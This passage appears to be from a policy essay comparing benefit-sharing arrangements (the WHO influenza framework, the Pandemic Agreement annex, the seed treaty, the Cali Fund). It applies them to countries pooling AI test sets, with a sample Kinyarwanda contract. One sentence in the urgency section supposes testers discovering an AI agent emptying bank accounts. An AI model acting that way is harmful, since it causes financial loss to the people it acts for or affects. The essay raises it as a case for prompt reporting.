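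H5N1 did not cause a pandemic in those years, but another influenza virus, H1N1, did in 2009. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. The WHO eventually distributed about 78 million donated doses, many of them after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

### How the influenza framework works

The framework uses two standard contracts. The first covers laboratories inside the WHO's network. These laboratories may share samples freely with each other but should not patent them. They must credit the laboratory that supplied a sample and try to involve its scientists in the research.

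The second contract covers companies and others outside the network. Before receiving samples, a vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO or reserve at least 10% at affordable prices. It can also donate or reserve antiviral drugs, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either on fair terms or without royalties. The vaccine commitments apply to doses as they are made, so the WHO should not have to wait for its share until rich countries have filled their orders.

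Under WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and diagnostics that use the laboratory network also pay cash every year to fund preparedness and the response to a pandemic. The total was set at $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run in 2010.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* gives the results so far:

| Benefit | Amount |
|---|---|
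| Cash collected from companies | $350 million |
| Contracts signed with companies and others outside the network | More than 100 |
| Share of future pandemic vaccine production | About 11% |
| Antiviral treatment courses | Up to 5 million |
| Diagnostic kits | 250,000 |
| Countries supported | 86 |

The cash is the only large benefit countries have received so far. The vaccines are still only promised, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. If factories made 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, the promised 11% would be 440 million, more than five times what the WHO distributed after 2009. But even with a contract in place, a company's home government can block exports, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

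The framework also has a gap, because its contracts cover physical samples but a company can increasingly design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence. AI test questions are more like sequences than samples, because anyone who has seen them can copy them. A country can attach conditions to a secret test set, but it loses most of its bargaining power once the questions leak.

### The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex

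After COVID-19, governments tried to extend this bargain to other diseases. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its most disputed part, the annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), for later. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it donated. The annex must settle who counts as a participating manufacturer and what binds them.

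The annex was due in May 2026, but members extended the deadline by a year. In July they discussed two proposals, one from the Africa Group and one from the EU. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) explains that both include binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO. They differ on where to keep samples and data, who may share them and when a company's obligations begin. More than 80 countries had submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Negotiators still disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms from which the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer.

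Developing countries have pushed hard for contracts, and almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round called for them (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Accounts of that round differ. Suerie Moon, a global health specialist in Geneva, described the agreement as in "continued limbo" (KBIA, 2026, *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*). Ramakrishnan, of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, also reported no consensus but saw the sides moving closer (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

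The next round ended on 13 November with progress on both access and benefits but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators will meet again in January, February and March and now aim to finish by May 2027. Members cannot begin ratifying the agreement until they adopt the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026). Countries that share AI tests could face the same delay if they agree on the principle of fair returns but leave the contract for later.

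### Why the shared seed system earned so little

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which took effect in 2004, created a common pool of seeds and other plant material from 64 crops and forages. Breeders in member countries can take samples under one standard contract instead of bargaining with each country of origin. Some of the money from new varieties was supposed to go back to farmers in developing countries through a fund.

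Under the standard contract, a company owes money only if it sells a variety containing material from the pool and stops others from using that variety for further research and breeding. It then pays 0.77% of sales. A patent often restricts further breeding, but the more common plant breeders' rights do not, so many companies owe nothing.

Suppose a company has annual sales of $1 million from such a variety and $10 million from the whole crop. It owes $7,700 a year if it has a restrictive patent on the variety, but nothing if it has only breeders' rights. The contract also offers a simpler option, 0.5% of all the company's sales of that crop, but this would cost $50,000 a year, so few companies had reason to choose it.

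Breeding a new variety can also take ten years or more, and companies can often find similar seeds in their own collections or elsewhere. The first mandatory payment, about $119,000 from a vegetable-seed company, came only in 2018. Governments have supplied most of the fund's money. Members have tried to move towards subscriptions, but talks on a reform package collapsed in 2019.

The Cali Fund, launched in 2025 to collect money from companies that profit from genetic sequences in online databases, has done even worse. It was expected to raise about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). A London School of Economics study identified 21,690 potential contributors, so the fund has received about 49 cents per potential contributor. Payment is voluntary,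 and in 2026 governments postponed decisions on the fund's rules until 2028.

| Arrangement | When a company pays | What users have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework | Every year that it uses the network | $350 million |
| Plant treaty | When it sells certain restricted varieties | First mandatory payment of about $119,000 after 14 years |
| Cali Fund | When it chooses to | $10,588 |

The influenza framework had advantages besides its payment rule. It deals with a fairly small industry, and vaccine makers also depend on the WHO's network for seasonal influenza strains. Still, the comparison favours a fixed annual fee for access over a share of sales from a future product.

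The plant treaty looks better when judged by access to seeds as well as by money. Every country grows crops that originated elsewhere, and members can use one another's seeds without negotiating each time. A shared pool of AI tests could be similarly useful, although a country needs computing power to run the tests, much as it needs breeders to use the seeds.

### Data licences and the CARE principles

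A community that openly shares test questions or language data can get nothing in return. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) warn that small countries could invest in shared AI resources in good faith and end up supplying large companies with free training material. They point to new licences that require users to give something back, such as money for maintenance or access to infrastructure.

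African legal researchers drafted the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which lets users in developing countries use a dataset on fairly open terms but requires users in richer countries to agree to share benefits. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, acts as a guardian of its Māori-language recordings and allows only uses that benefit Māori people.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out the thinking behind such licences. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A community should benefit from its data and decide how others use it. Those who use the data should account for that use, and the community's view of harm should count. The principles concern Indigenous peoples, so they do not automatically apply to every national language. But they raise the question of whether the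 government or the people who supplied the data should control it, which treaties between states often do not address.

A licence alone is weak protection for a test set. It binds only those who accept it or need permission under copyright law, and countries differ on whether training a model requires permission. Secrecy and a signed contract give the owner more control.

### A contract for a test set in Kinyarwanda

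Suppose Rwanda builds 1,000 questions in Kinyarwanda about health advice and offers them to a pool of countries. It keeps 800 secret and releases 200 for practice. Like the influenza framework, the pool could use one contract for its member institutes and another for developers. The main terms might be:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Rwanda keeps the questions and can withdraw them if it leaves or if someone breaks the contract. |
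| Reuse | Members may use them to test models for three years. Selling, translating or passing them on needs Rwanda's written consent. |
| Training | Nobody may train a model on the secret questions, or on the answers and marks. Training on the practice questions requires a separate licence. |
| Scoring | A Rwandan panel writes the marking guide. An automated scorer must catch at least 90% of the answers that the panel rejects. |
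| Access | Rwanda can rerun the test on every model the pool tests, with computing for eight full runs a year. |
| Publication | Rwanda gets the results and full records 30 days early and can publish its own analysis. Neither the pool nor the developer can veto it, but they can ask for dangerous details to be left out. |
| Fixes | The developer replies within 60 days, stating which failures it will fix, and the pool then repeats the test. |
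| Renewal | The pool pays for 200 new secret questions a year. The contract ends after three years unless both sides renew it. |

The scoring rule measures missed failures because a high overall agreement rate can hide them, as it did with the Japanese answers in the February 2025 joint test.

Rwanda presumably wants models to improve in Kinyarwanda, but developers need examples to improve them, and the ban on training limits which examples they can use. The practice questions and a description of the failures can help developers, while the secret questions show whether a model has really improved or only memorised the practice set.

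If each question takes an hour to write and check, at $15 an hour, the original 1,000 questions cost $15,000. Replacing 200 questions after each of the first two years costs another $6,000. Five developers could cover the whole $21,000 by paying $1,400 a year each for three years. A single payment of $15,000 would leave Rwanda to pay for the upkeep or let the test go out of date.

Rwanda might not get all of this. A developer could refuse access, or offer to hire its own Kinyarwanda speakers. Rwanda should probably give up some of the money before it gives up the rights to rerun the test and publish the results, since without them it would have to take the developer's word that the model had improved.

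### The New Delhi Commitments

In February 2026, thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, *For People, Planet, and Progress*, 2026). They promised to publish aggregate information about how people use AI and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. To strengthen testing, they are to work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

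This is useful recognition of a gap. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. But the promise is voluntary and vague. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) notes that the announcement included no timetable, measures of success or oversight. Companies are supposed to publish usage data by the next summit, in 2027, but The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) gives no deadline for the language tests.

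The Commitments also do not say what local partners should receive. A company could ask a university for 1,000 questions in Telugu, use them privately and still claim to have kept its promise. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities involved what has improved. That would at least give contributors two of the benefits in Rwanda's contract.

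There is little public evidence that the pledge has led the companies to do much new testing. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) announced a test of Indian languages and culture that covers 12 languages and drew on local experts, but this was three months before the summit. Anthropic announced work on locally relevant tests with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI around the time it signed. This work fits the pledge well, but that does not show that the pledge caused it.

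One of the clearest advances since then came from outside the signatories. In August 2026, AI4Bharat, a research group backed by the university IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India. As Shinde reports in *AI4Bharat, Josh Talks launch Voice of India AI evaluation platform*, the platform tests individual models, then complete systems under real conditions, and repeats audits after deployment. Financial Express' *India’s AI push creates market for localised evaluation* describes a growing market for such services, because businesses need systems that handle regional accents, background noise and people who switch between languages. India's market is large enough to pay for this work, but a language with 500,000 speakers may never attract a commercial tester.

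Companies are expected to report progress through a framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says that reports received by 1 September 2026 will feed into its next review. Those reports could reveal more about the language pledge, but Brookings, an American think tank, found that reports under the framework are difficult to compare and that the framework needs stronger verification. Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the Indian technology industry association Nasscom, called voluntary approaches "necessary but woefully insufficient" in Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). He was speaking about AI safety in general, but the criticism also applies to the language pledge, which has no deadline.

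### Whether bargaining slows urgent sharing

In January 2020, Chinese scientists put the genome of the COVID-19 virus in a public database, and vaccine developers began work almost at once. If a month of negotiation over benefits had come first, many more people could have died. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, argues that making access to pathogens conditional on benefits impedes the scientific collaboration needed in an emergency. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) also doubts that this condition gives countries much leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere.

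Developing countries answer that speed did not bring them vaccines in the last pandemic. According to Moon, they want firm guarantees that if they share a sample, they will receive the products developed from it. Once they have shared the sample, they have much less to bargain with.

The two sides can reconcile their concerns more easily if the terms are ready before the emergency. In AI evaluation, a country that discovers an agent emptying bank accounts should report it immediately and without conditions. In return, a standing contract could require the developer to reply within days and share its fix. A test set on health advice is less urgent, so its owner can take a few weeks to agree on a price. If the talks take longer, the pool could use the test under standard terms while a panel decides the payment.

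Love proposes enforcing benefit-sharing when governments authorise and buy medical products, because that is when they have power over manufacturers. Small countries that buy AI together could likewise require benefit-sharing in their contracts, even if a developer could find Kinyarwanda speakers elsewhere.

### Whether anyone can trace the value

Only 16% of sequences in the main genetic databases include their country of origin, according to a 2024 study that Asianet Newsable cites. The value of a contribution to an AI model is even harder to work out. Nobody can say how much of a model's improvement in Hindi came from one group's 1,000 examples among trillions of words of training data.

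Test sets are easier to track as long as they stay secret, because a host can record whose questions it ran on which models. The pool can then pay countries for their work and for the use of their tests, without estimating anyone's share of a company's profits. But payment by use alone would favour widely spoken languages. Suppose three countries each spend $10,000 a year to maintain a test, and developers pay the pool $60,000.

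| Share of test runs | Payment by use alone | Upkeep first, then the rest by use |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $48,000 | $34,000 |
| 15% | $9,000 | $14,500 |
| 5% | $3,000 | $11,500 |

Two of the three countries lose money under the first rule and may stop maintaining their tests, while all three cover their costs under the second. The pool would need to check quality before paying, or members could submit thousands of machine-translated questions and be paid to maintain them.

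### When governments keep the benefits

A government may accept computing time and training for its own institute while the people who wrote and marked the questions get a small fee or nothing. Promising communities a share of a fund also does little for them if the fund is nearly empty. Half of the Cali Fund's money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, but with $10,588 in the fund, that is only $5,294 worldwide.

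South Africa's rooibos tea industry is a more encouraging example. Under a 2019 agreement, it pays Khoi and San communities a levy of 1.5% of the farm-gate price in recognition of their traditional knowledge of the plant. The levy applies to the whole crop, so nobody has to trace a particular packet of tea to a particular community.

For a test set, the pool could pay annotators directly at an agreed rate and publish what each government receives. A committee of local experts and people who speak the language could approve new uses of the questions and withdraw them if someone breaks the conditions of use. Its members would need fixed terms and a way for other speakers to replace them, because no single organisation can represent everyone who speaks a language like Kiswahili, which is used in several countries.

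Governments may also have political reasons to control a test. Speakers of a minority language might want to know whether a model gives them worse advice about land rights, while their government might not want this tested. The pool should let community organisations contribute questions under their own contracts and receive the results directly, so that they can publish without government permission.
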